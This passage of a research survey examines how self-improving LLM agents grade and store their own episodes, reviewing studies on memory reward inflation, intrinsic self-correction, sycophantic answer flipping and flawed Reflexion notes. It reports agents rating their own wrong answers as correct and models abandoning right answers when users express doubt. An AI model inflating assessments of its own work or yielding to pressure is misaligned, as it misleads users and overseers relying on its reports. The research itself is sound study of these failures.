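A judge's verdict on a benchmark affects one comparison. An agent that saves its verdict may act on it many times. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study agents that store each episode with a grade and use the grade later to decide how far to rely on that episode. They define the bias of a grade as

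b = r − U

where r is the grade the agent gave itself and U is the episode's true usefulness, which the researchers can check and the agent cannot. If correct answers have U = 1 and wrong ones U = 0, a wrong answer with a grade of 1 has a bias of 1, and a correct answer with the same grade has a bias of 0. The definition covers ignorance as well as favouritism, since it involves no comparison with how the model would grade anyone else.

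On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31 per cent of its own wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 marked 41 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 54 per cent. The researchers checked correctness differently for different models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

Asadolahi and colleagues use "Echo Gap" to mean both that wrong episodes get inflated grades and that the most inflated ones have the most influence later. This is different from a lesson repeating the trained prior, because an agent can also overrate an episode whose content its trained prior made unlikely.

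An episode's influence, in their model, is the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by the trust the agent places in it. Inflated grades can raise both. Take a store with W wrong and R correct episodes, in which correct episodes have a grade of 1 and wrong ones have a grade of b where an honest grader would give 0. The total influence of the wrong episodes grows by a factor A:

A = A₁ × A₂

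A₁ = e^(b/T) × (W + R e^(1/T)) / (W e^(b/T) + R e^(1/T))

A₂ = τ(b) / τ(0)

A₁ is the growth in retrieval. The smaller T is, the more strongly retrieval favours high grades. A₂ is the growth in trust. τ is the weight the agent gives to a retrieved episode of a given grade.

Suppose the store holds two wrong episodes and eight correct ones, T is 1, and the agent has given the wrong ones a grade of 1 instead of 0, so b is 1. An episode with a grade of 0 has a retrieval weight of 1, and one with a grade of 1 has a weight of e, about 2.72. With accurate grades, the wrong episodes would account for 2 / (2 + 8 × 2.72), or 8.4 per cent of retrievals. With inflated grades, all ten episodes have the same weight, so the wrong ones account for 20 per cent, and A₁ is about 2.4. If the agent also gives a highly graded episode twice the weight of a poorly graded one, A₂ is 2, and the wrong episodes have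 about 4.7 times the influence they would have had with accurate grades.

Many agents retrieve episodes by similarity to the current task, without using grades. For these agents, A₁ is 1 and inflation has an effect only through trust. If the agent never sees the grades either, A₂ is also 1 and inflation of this kind has no effect.

### Why a second judge may not help

An obvious remedy is to have another model grade the episodes again. Let V be the second judge's score and ν = V − U its error. If the agent moves each stored grade a fraction α of the way towards V, the new bias is

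b′ = (1 − α) b + α ν

If a model gives its own wrong answer a grade of 1, the bias b is 1. Suppose α is one half. A second judge that makes the same mistake also gives the answer a 1, so ν is 1 and the bias stays at 1. A judge that spots the error gives it a 0, and the bias falls to one half. More generally, if the second judge repeats a share β of the first judge's bias and makes no other errors, the new bias b′ is (1 − α(1 − β)) b. With α still at one half, a judge that repeats 80 per cent of the bias removes only a tenth of it.

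The correction works best when the second judge's errors are unrelated to the first's. Asadolahi and colleagues call this a necessary condition, but by their formula a judge that shares only part of the bias can still remove some of it. Unrelated errors aren't sufficient either, because the second judge's verdicts must also correlate with the truth.

Several candidates were compared on answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had graded itself. Each candidate lowered the grades it flagged as suspect, and the last column of the table below gives the correlation between stored grades and true correctness afterward. The correlation was 0.22 before any correction.

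| Second judge | Correlation with the truth | Correlation of its errors with the original bias | Grades against truth, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, answering again | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved documents | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered again, its errors were almost unrelated to the original bias, but its scores also had little relation to the truth. The GPT models, though from another company, still tended to approve the same wrong answers. Pooling three of them did not help, and when all three agreed, they were right only 21 per cent of the time. The documents worked far better, partly because looking up a factual question comes close to finding the answer key. The figures also depend on few correct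 answers, since only 15 of the 144 that the agent had marked as correct were right.

### A test on database queries

Asadolahi and colleagues tested whether inflated grades harm a working agent, using BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that a model must turn into database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar earlier episodes with their grades, wrote a query, graded it without seeing the right answer, and stored the result. It graded leniently, approving 90 per cent of its correct queries and 76 per cent of its wrong ones.

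The researchers compared this agent with one that had no memory and one whose grades they corrected using simple checks. The checks flagged a query if it crashed, timed out, gave different results when repeated, returned nothing when the question called for an answer, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. The agent then lowered the grade of the flagged episode but did not change its content. About 90 per cent of the flagged queries were wrong, compared with 46 per cent of all queries.

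The agent answered 52.4 per cent of the questions correctly without memory, 54.0 per cent with self-graded memory, and 56.9 per cent with corrected grades. These gaps are small, about 25 and 44 questions out of 1,534, and are averaged over only two runs that took the questions in different orders. The correction gained 3.9 percentage points in one run and 1.9 in the other, where the 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.2 to 3.6. Even with inflated grades, the agent did slightly better with memory than without it. The correction also adds information from running the queries, which may contribute as much to the gain as removing the bias does.

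The paper also claims that wrong episodes lead to more wrong episodes. The agent failed on 32 per cent of questions when it wrongly trusted none of the episodes it retrieved, and on 61 per cent when it wrongly trusted all of them. From these figures, the researchers calculate that 45 per cent of the episodes the agent trusted should end up wrong, compared with 28 per cent if wrong episodes didn't affect later answers. They observed 42 per cent.

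The lower estimate, however, assumes that an agent unaffected by bad memories would fail on only 32 per cent of questions, whereas the agent with no memory failed on 47.6 per cent. If a grader passes 76 per cent of those failures and 90 per cent of the successes, 43 per cent of the episodes it approves are wrong even without any feedback from memory (0.362 / (0.362 + 0.472)). That fits the observation at least as well. Questions that resemble earlier failures are probably hard for the same reasons. The researchers found the same pattern within each of three levels of difficulty, but levels that broad can't rule out this explanation. The gain from correcting the grades is better evidence that inflation does harm, because the researchers changed the grades directly.

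### From the grade to the lesson

The BIRD agent stored queries with grades attached, and the correction changed only the grades. In other designs, such as ReasoningBank, the model's verdict also affects what the agent writes. If that verdict is too generous, the agent will write up a failed attempt as a strategy worth repeating. The lesson would be wrong, but it could still depend heavily on the episode. For example, the agent might recommend an odd step it had taken by chance.

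An accurate grade does not guarantee a good lesson either. The household agent correctly identified its attempt as a failure but wrongly attributed the failure to its search order. A grade is a single number, so it is compatible with many lessons. To write a useful lesson, the agent has to identify the error, which is a separate ability from recognizing that it failed.

An experimenter could use the labels from Chae and colleagues to test whether ownership affects the lessons a model writes. They would show the model the same transcript, with a known result, labelled either as its own work or as another model's, and compare the lessons. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues had models judge failures as actor and as auditor. The role changed where Qwen3-4B placed the blame, but not where GPT-5.1 did. If lessons follow the same pattern, ownership will distort those written by some models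 but not others.

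## Why models miss their own errors without outside help

Premise 2 is that a model without outside help misses its own errors. Researchers usually test this by asking a model to check its answer without giving it any new information, which they call intrinsic self-correction. An agent faces the same task whenever it has to write a note after an episode that ended with no test result, error message or user comment. If it overlooks a mistake, the note will probably repeat the belief that caused the mistake.

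### Gains that depended on knowing the answer

Several papers in 2023 reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used three prompts to ask the model a question, have it review its answer for problems, and have it answer again in light of the review. They allowed up to two rounds of review and revision.

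In some of the earlier experiments, the program stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues first ran the procedure that way, then ran it without the correct answers, so the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school maths problems (GSM8K), five-option questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA).

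| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Loop stops at the correct answer | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Some algebra shows why the stopping rule mattered so much. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

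change in accuracy = (1 − a) f − a d

Stopping revision once the answer is correct means the model never spoils a right answer, so its accuracy cannot fall. Without that rule, accuracy rises only if f/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the starting accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers the model fixes, and d is the share of right answers it spoils. GPT-4 started at 95.5 per cent on the maths problems, so to improve it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones.

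The rule also helps the model by eliminating wrong options. GPT-3.5 got 24.2 per cent of the everyday-knowledge questions wrong at first. Two guesses among the four remaining options, without repeats, would have corrected half of those answers and raised accuracy to 87.9 per cent. The measured accuracy was 89.7 per cent, so most of the gain required no understanding of the error.

The wording of the review prompt explains some of the losses. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on the maths problems fell from 91.5 to 91.0 per cent, or one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama 2's accuracy still fell from 62.0 to 41.5 per cent.

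Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompts alone enable a model to correct itself on general tasks. Models could correct themselves with reliable external feedback, or after training for it on large amounts of data. A few tasks also made checking unusually easy, such as questions with several answers that the model could verify one at a time.

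Kamoi and colleagues add that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give. In one earlier experiment, models wrote text under a set of constraints, and reviewing their own answers raised the score from 44 to 67. Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions in the first prompt and got 81.8 without review. Reviewing then lowered the score to 75.1.

### Doubt without information

A user can also prompt a model to reconsider without telling it anything about the answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment, a set of 67,640 short conversations of this kind. A model answered a question that had a fixed set of possible answers, a simulated user challenged it, and the researchers recorded whether the model changed its answer. They used ten models, seven tasks and five challenges.

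When asked only "Are you sure?", the models changed 27.3 per cent of their answers, and accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points. When told "I don't think so, are you sure?", they changed 57.3 per cent, and accuracy fell by 22.9 points. The averages over all five challenges, 46 per cent and 17 points, include cases where the user openly disagreed. Laban and colleagues attribute the effect to sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user at the expense of accuracy.

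When asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 36.4 per cent of their wrong answers and 24.8 per cent of their right ones, so they could distinguish weak answers from strong ones to some extent. But they were only about 1.5 times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. When most first answers are right, that ratio is too low to improve accuracy, and the models replaced some of the abandoned wrong answers with other wrong ones.

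If an agent writes "my approach was wrong" because it was prompted to look for faults, the lesson may depart from its trained prior without being a revision, since nothing in the episode gave a reason for the change.

### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an answer may not know the right one, or may know it but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places.

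The experiment starts with a question and a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1. In one condition, Tsui inserts the wrong answer into the model's own reply, as if the model had just written it, and lets the model continue. In the other, he puts the same words in the user's message. A separate model then checks whether the final answer is correct. In the example Tsui prints, the model stops after "The answer is 3" when the words are in its own reply, but explains that the answer is 2 when they come from the user.

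The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 problems with errors that language models had really made. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, one small model reached the right answer in 36.3 per cent of the maths problems when the error was in its own reply and in 55.6 per cent when it was in the user's message. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35 per cent. The average blind spot across 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5 per cent. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since these models could often correct the error when it came from a user.

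Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7 to 90.2 per cent, nearly the same as that of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When he trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these datasets, its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent.

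He also compared the internal activations of two small models, the numbers a network computes as it reads, when an error was in the model's own reply and when the same error was in a user's message. He then averaged the differences. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for a user's message generally made the models correct their own replies more often. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

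Every test item contains an error, so the results for "Wait" don't show how often the word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Tsui also acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A user's message calls for a new reply, but a model continuing its own text can stop, so part of the blind spot may be a habit of ending a reply once it contains an answer.

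Moving an error out of the model's own reply also seems to help much less with genuine mistakes. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent, which he treats as a lower bound on the share of errors they had the knowledge to catch.

### Neutral prompts and checkable answers

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, dispute the negative findings. They argue that a prompt such as "find problems with your answer" implies that there are problems. In one example, a model is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly answers "field". When told to find problems, it notes that snakes also live in forests and changes its answer to "tropical forest".

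Liu and colleagues used neutral prompts instead of ones that asked the model to find problems, and set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Average accuracy rose in all four of their main models, by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89.1 to 80.5 per cent with the prompt that asked for problems. Randomness can't fully explain the earlier losses, since Huang and colleagues had also used a temperature of zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2.

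The gains were larger in two models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The 14-billion-parameter version rose from 73.7 to 85.4 per cent on average. But it started below the 3-billion-parameter version, which scored 80.6, so its first answers were probably not its best. Reviewing may also have helped simply by making the model reason. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35 per cent when it answered without explaining and 75.92 after a review in which it reasoned before judging its answer. It also scored 75.92 when it reasoned in its first answer, without a review.

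More recent evidence suggests that the task matters more than the wording. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five groups of newer models review their answers on six benchmarks. With the models pooled, accuracy or game score improved on every benchmark. The largest gains came on logic problems in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula holds. Such a setting is hard to find but easy to check. Reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1 per cent of any model's answers from right to wrong.

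The balance was less favourable on other tasks. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75 per cent of all answers and spoiled 13.25 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 16.5 to 23.5 per cent on an exam of expert-level questions, but it spoiled more than half of the answers it had first got right. When so few answers are right at first, a model's accuracy rises even if it corrects wrong answers at only a fifth of the rate at which it spoils right ones. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell where it went wrong.

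Reviewing also uses extra calls to the model, which could instead be used to answer again from scratch. Stav and colleagues did not compare the two. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with debate among copies of GPT-3.5, another way to use extra calls. A majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2 per cent of the maths problems right, against 83.0 per cent for nine answers produced in debate.

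### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning that rewards working that leads to a correct answer, and train others on working that such models produced. Either kind of training might teach a model to notice errors as it works.

On Tsui's benchmark, reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6 per cent of the maths errors inserted in its own reply and 88.9 per cent of the same errors in a user's message. This nearly refutes the comparative form of premise 2, since the model found errors in its own output as often as in the user's message.

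But a model that treats all work alike can still miss most mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models. They compared each possible answer a model reached within a response with the next one. The answer stayed the same over 90 per cent of the time, and for most models it changed from wrong to right less than 2 per cent of the time. The text after the first possible answer made up between 16.8 and 47.8 per cent of the total length but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

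Many of those steps had nothing to correct, because the first answer was already right. Suppose, for example, that a model was right 80 per cent of the time at first and gained 3 points by continuing. It would have fixed a net 15 per cent of its first mistakes, which shows some ability to correct itself, but only a small one for so much text.

These results are compatible with Tsui's. A reasoning model may correct many errors before it reaches its first answer, where Kang and colleagues would not have counted them. Their training experiments, in which they trained two ordinary models on reasoning records containing either one or six successive answers, support this. The total amount of text was the same. The six-answer records improved final accuracy by about 4 points, almost all of it from better first answers, with later corrections contributing 0.3 points.

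Training doesn't reliably produce self-correction either. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) reports that asking for self-correction lowered accuracy in every case until reinforcement learning had taught the model when to change an answer. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that such training failed to produce self-correction in Korean when the model reasoned poorly in that language. It also cites Kumar and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on examples of correction learned to fix the original model's errors but not their own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on artificial errors was not enough, even when those errors covered the plausible mistakes. Tsui tested the retrained Llama model on inserted errors, so the model's improvement may not carry over fully to its own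 mistakes.

The 2023 finding no longer holds in general. Newer models can often repair an answer that they can check step by step, and reasoning models fix errors as they work. But models are still weak at reviewing a finished answer that is hard to verify. On the expert-level exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 1.2 points after a review, which was not statistically significant, and it changed more than a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also reports failures of self-correction in small reasoning models. Stronger models released since these studies may do better.

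### A fresh session

If a model overlooks errors partly because they are in its own earlier text, a new session that receives only the finished work might find more of them. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts), Song planted five errors in each, and the model reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that matched a planted error with the share of planted errors found.

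| Review | What the model could see | F1 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Only the finished work | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The finished work and the original request | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.7 |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session. Its lead over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and either way the model found only about 1.4 of the five errors. In the first version of the paper, Song claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. He narrowed the claim after finding that it came from the first of three runs, and that he could not verify the records of one same-session run.

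The remaining comparison is also confounded. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones in English, and the program that matched findings to errors relied partly on Korean keywords. Planted errors may also favour the original session, because the model's earlier reasoning did not lead to them and the history therefore gave it less reason to defend them than it would a genuine mistake.

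### Notes written during and after the session

An agent is at a disadvantage when it writes a note in the same session as its error. The error is in its own output, surrounded by the reasoning that produced it, and there may be no outside result to contradict it. Agents that write notes as they work, such as MemGPT, often work under these conditions. A request for a note does at least make the model write something new, which the models in Tsui's study did not have to do when they continued their own replies.

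A later session can read the same events as a log, which places the error in its input. Reflexion can come close to this within a single run if the program puts the record of the attempt in a new prompt. This should help with errors that the model has the knowledge to catch, though Tsui's figures for genuine mistakes suggest the gain would be modest. A log labelled as the agent's own work might also bring back some of the favouritism found in self-grading. The later session needs the full log, because a summary written in the first session may omit the error or describe it as a success.

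Song tested finished work, not lessons in a memory store, so his result is only indirect evidence about lessons. Zhu and colleagues studied lessons and found that fewer lessons endorsed a mistake when a separate model wrote them. But their comparison changed too many other things at once to isolate the effect of a fresh session.

A direct test would keep the model and the transcript fixed and vary only whether the model writes its lesson at the end of the original session or in a new one. Some transcripts should contain no mistake, because otherwise a model that reports an error after every episode would get a perfect score.

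## What outside feedback changes in the lessons agents store

Premise 3 is that the feedback agents usually receive is too coarse to correct their errors. In the number-list example, suppose the model's experience justifies odds of 9 to 1 that the program failed because of a missing check rather than a wrong method. If the agent learns only that the program failed, the odds stay at 9 to 1, because either fault would have made it fail. Even a perfect reasoner would then follow its prior and blame the missing check in its note. Learning that the program gave a wrong answer on a list with negative numbers, without crashing, could overturn that diagnosis, because this result is much more likely if the method is wrong.

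Most agents receive a verdict and also see how the environment responded to each action, so the test of premise 3 depends partly on whether models use those responses when they write lessons.

### Notes about the wrong task

Dixit and colleagues make the most direct case for the premise. They took published logs of Reflexion agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks. The agents wrote at least one note in 50 of the tasks. To find notes that had stopped changing, the researchers calculated a repetition rate for each task:

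repetition rate = notes that nearly copy an earlier note / (number of notes − 1)

A near-copy scores at least 0.85 on a text similarity scale from 0 to 1. The rate of near-copies was at least one half in 16 of the 50 tasks. The agents needed an average of 7.6 attempts in those 16 tasks and 1.5 in the others.

None of the 121 notes from these tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent wrote fourteen notes about a tomato and a microwave, although the program restated its real task, cooling a mug, at the start of every attempt. In some of the other tasks, the notes kept the right destination and replaced only the object. The researchers picked the tasks because their notes repeated, so this result does not describe Reflexion's notes in general.

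To test whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with up to ten attempts each, wiping the agent's memory before every attempt. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt; with notes, these had taken seven and eight attempts. It never solved the other 14, and the researchers conclude that these were beyond the model's ability.

The paper's own figures cast doubt on that conclusion. It lists how many trials the original agent needed to solve each of the 16 tasks, from 2 to 14. These counts add up to 121, the same as the number of notes, as one would expect if the agent wrote a note after each failure and then succeeded. An agent that failed all 15 attempts would have written 14 or 15 notes, and 15 of the 16 tasks have 13 or fewer. Yet the same table lists 0 of 16 tasks as solved, and according to the text none were solved within ten attempts, although 12 of the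 counts are below ten. Shinn and colleagues reported that their agent completed 130 of the 134 tasks, which would leave at most four of these 16 unsolved. However, they name GPT-3 as the model, so the logs may come from a different run.

If the counts are right, agents with false notes solved, within ten attempts, ten tasks that the agent without notes could not. Either the notes helped even though they named the wrong object, or the new runs differed from the old ones in some other way, such as the model version. Either way, the 14 failures are weak evidence that the tasks were too hard.

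### Where the tomato came from

The prompt is a simpler explanation for the tomatoes in the mug notes than an inclination in GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights to write about tomatoes. Shinn and colleagues built their household agent on ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions, and reused two worked examples from ReAct's prompts for each task. A guide to those prompt files, *prompts 目录说明*, gives the example for cooling tasks as "cool some tomato and put it in microwave". The agent probably wrote about the example instead of its own task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that ReAct burdens developers with writing examples for each type of problem, and a model that relies so heavily on an example might also copy its details.

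The logs would help test whether the agents were copying from the guide. Its example for heating tasks puts an egg on a dining table, so if the agents were copying, their notes in heating tasks should mention eggs. But Dixit and colleagues name the false object only in the mug case.

A labelling mistake could also explain the result. The researchers took the correct object from each task's directory name, and they do not report checking it against the task line in the log. If the directories and logs did not match, accurate notes would look false. That would explain why the count was exactly zero and why agents solved their tasks with notes about the wrong object.

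Neither explanation means that the notes repeat the model's trained priors. Details copied from a worked example come from the prompt, not from the weights or the episode. The weights may still affect how readily a model copies, since GPT-4o mini named the right object in all 142 notes it wrote on the same 16 tasks. It solved only two of them, the same number that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved without notes. It also made a new kind of error in one task, where it wrote its notes as numbered plans and then submitted lines of planning text as actions. For nine attempts in a row, the environment returned "Nothing happens." at every step.

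### Picking out the failures by program

Dixit and colleagues argue that a model told only that it failed, and not which step went wrong, invents a plausible cause. They therefore wrote a program that searched the log for actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" and actions the agent had repeated. The program listed these in the prompt, and the model had to explain each one before it wrote a new plan.

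The share of notes that named the right object rose from zero to 86 per cent, or 134 of 156. This is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because the new prompt also repeated the task and included an instruction to name exact objects and locations, so the model could name the mug by copying the task line. The average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, which is better evidence that the notes reflected what happened, though notes that each quote a different list of failures will differ anyway.

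The agent now solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than it had solved with no memory. The additional task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, and the agent had been following a search route that suited another room. Once the prompt showed which action had failed, the agent looked for a different lamp and finished the task.

The program added no information about the household, since every "Nothing happens" was already in the log the model had read. It changed which part of the log the model attended to. So in this task the feedback was detailed enough to help, but the model had failed to use it, which supports premise 2 more than premise 3.

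The researchers repeated the experiment on four HumanEval problems where the notes had barely changed, this time quoting the failed test and the type of error in the prompt. In the original run of one problem, nine notes attributed the failure to the program not updating its lower and upper bounds, and none identified the input that caused an endless loop. With the new prompt, all 18 notes mentioned the error type, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44. But the fall came entirely from two problems that the agent solved on the first attempt, which counted as zero because they produced no notes. In the other two, repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00. The agent solved two of the four problems in each run, but not the same two. A repeated note may be reasonable if the same test keeps failing, but these results are no evidence that more specific feedback made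 the notes more responsive.

Dixit and colleagues also compare benchmarks. They report that notes froze in 17 per cent of the problems that needed notes in HumanEval, where agents see test results, compared with 32 per cent of the household tasks and 82 per cent of tasks in a simulated online shop. These benchmarks differ in much more than feedback. The 46 per cent figure for a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, is instead the share of questions the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts. The researchers also interpret some repetition rates as rates of self-correction, which would reverse their meaning.

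An agent that receives only a verdict may not work out what it did wrong. In 121 of 218 repeated shopping notes, the agent recorded that it had clicked the wrong item, or something similar, without identifying which size, colour or price requirement it had missed.

### What a model can do with a bare verdict

In an experiment by Shinn and colleagues on 100 HotpotQA questions, a model improved when the only feedback it received was whether each answer was correct. It also had the passages that contained the answer. Retrying alone never fixed a question the model had failed, but with written notes, accuracy rose by 14 points. Some of that gain could have come from seeing the previous wrong answer and avoiding it, so they also tested prompts that included the latest attempt but no note. Adding a note to those prompts raised accuracy by another 8 points. The feedback carried little information,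 but the passages held the evidence the model needed to find its mistake.

Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, compared how different kinds of notes affect accuracy when a model retries a question. Nine models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions. After each wrong answer, the model saw the right one and wrote several kinds of notes about its mistake. A program then deleted the answers from the notes, and the model tried the question again with one note in its prompt. In a control condition, the model learned only that it had been wrong. Since the models retried only the questions they had missed, accuracy could not fall.

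| Text in the prompt for the second try | GPT-4's accuracy (per cent) | Median gain over the control, nine models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 78.6 | – |
| Only that the first answer was wrong (control) | 82.7 | – |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2 | 0.6 |
| General advice | 84.0 | 1.1 |
| Instructions for this problem | 84.9 | 2.0 |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6 | 5.6 |
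| Worked solution | 92.5 | 9.8 |

General advice is the closest of these to a lesson, and it added only about a point, even though the model knew the right answer when it wrote the advice. Explanations and solutions helped more, but as Renze and Guven acknowledge, they can hint at the answer even after the program has deleted it. So a model can lose most of the value of excellent feedback when it generalises. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its sample advice includes "Always read the question carefully and understand the problem", which a model could write without seeing any question. General advice might have been more useful on other questions, but Renze and Guven tested it only on the question the model had failed.

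### Lessons that endorse a mistake

Zhu and colleagues examined a different fault, the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which a stored lesson recommends or justifies an error the agent made during the task. The term excludes accurate records of failures and new errors that the model introduces while writing the lesson. In one of their illustrations, an airline forbids customers to pay for reservation changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to do so, the system rejects the payment, and the agent decides that it took the steps in the wrong order. It stores advice to reorder the steps and try again. The lesson reflects the rejection but still recommends the forbidden payment.

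Three annotators compared stored lessons with the records of retail customer-service tasks, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. Each task had at least one failed run.

| Method | Runs the writer saw | Writer | Reviewers | Lessons endorsing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct self-reflection | One | The acting model | None | 22% |
| ReasoningBank | One | The acting model, after judging its own success | None | 16% |
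| ReasoningBank, parallel version | Four, by one model | The acting model | None | 11% |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | Four, by two models | A third model | Both acting models, each with a veto | 5% |

The last row resembles the test in which only the writer changes, because a model that took no part in the task writes the lesson. But the share of bad lessons had already halved when the acting model still wrote them and could compare four runs. Comparing runs gives the writer real evidence. For example, if the system rejects a certificate in one run and accepts a gift card in another, the writer can see that the method of payment made the difference. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the annotators read, so the drop from 11 to 5 per cent could reflect only a handful of lessons.

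The researchers tested some of the method's changes separately by measuring how often an agent completed retail tasks with the finished notes. The agent completed 82.2 per cent of tasks without memory and 88.6 per cent with notes from the full method. When a single model played every role in separate calls, the agent completed between 86.6 and 87.1 per cent, depending on the model, so at least two thirds of the gain did not require a second model. When the method left out the reviewers, the agent completed 87.1 per cent.

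In another experiment, the agent used its lessons on tasks other than those they were written from. Averaged over airline, retail and telecom tasks, it succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time without memory, 76.5 per cent with lessons from direct self-reflection and 85.1 per cent with lessons from the full method. The lessons from direct self-reflection could have made almost no difference because they repeated the model's priors, or because they were too narrow to apply to other tasks.

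Of the lessons the outside writer proposed, 80 per cent were correct, and the reviewers removed most of the incorrect ones. One reviewer rejected 60 per cent of the incorrect lessons and the other 68 per cent. When either could veto a lesson, they rejected 88 per cent of the incorrect lessons, but also 18 per cent of the correct ones. If the reviewers missed incorrect lessons independently, both would approve 12.8 per cent of them (0.40 × 0.32). The actual figure was 12 per cent, so their errors seem to have been largely unrelated, unlike those of the GPT judges that Asadolahi and colleagues tested.

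Zhu and colleagues also told the reviewers to reject any lesson that was just common sense the model already knew, though this filter relies on a model to recognise such lessons. The reviewers saw only the existing records and never tested a lesson in a new run.

To measure the damage that bad lessons do, the researchers picked new retail tasks where the agent retrieved a lesson endorsing a mistake. They ran the agent 60 times with the lesson, 60 times without it, and 60 times with its false claim corrected.

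| Lesson | Same mistake recurred | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Left as written | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Without the lesson, the agent still made the mistake in 30 per cent of runs. Other notes in its prompt may have contributed, but the agent was probably already inclined to make this error, and the stored lesson strengthened the inclination. The corrected lesson reduced the rate to below 30 per cent, so a note can move an agent away from an error it tends to make if someone supplies the right content. Zhu and colleagues chose these cases because the lessons were bad, and they don't say how many distinct tasks the 60 runs covered, so the size of the effect may not generalise.

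### Repairs that last

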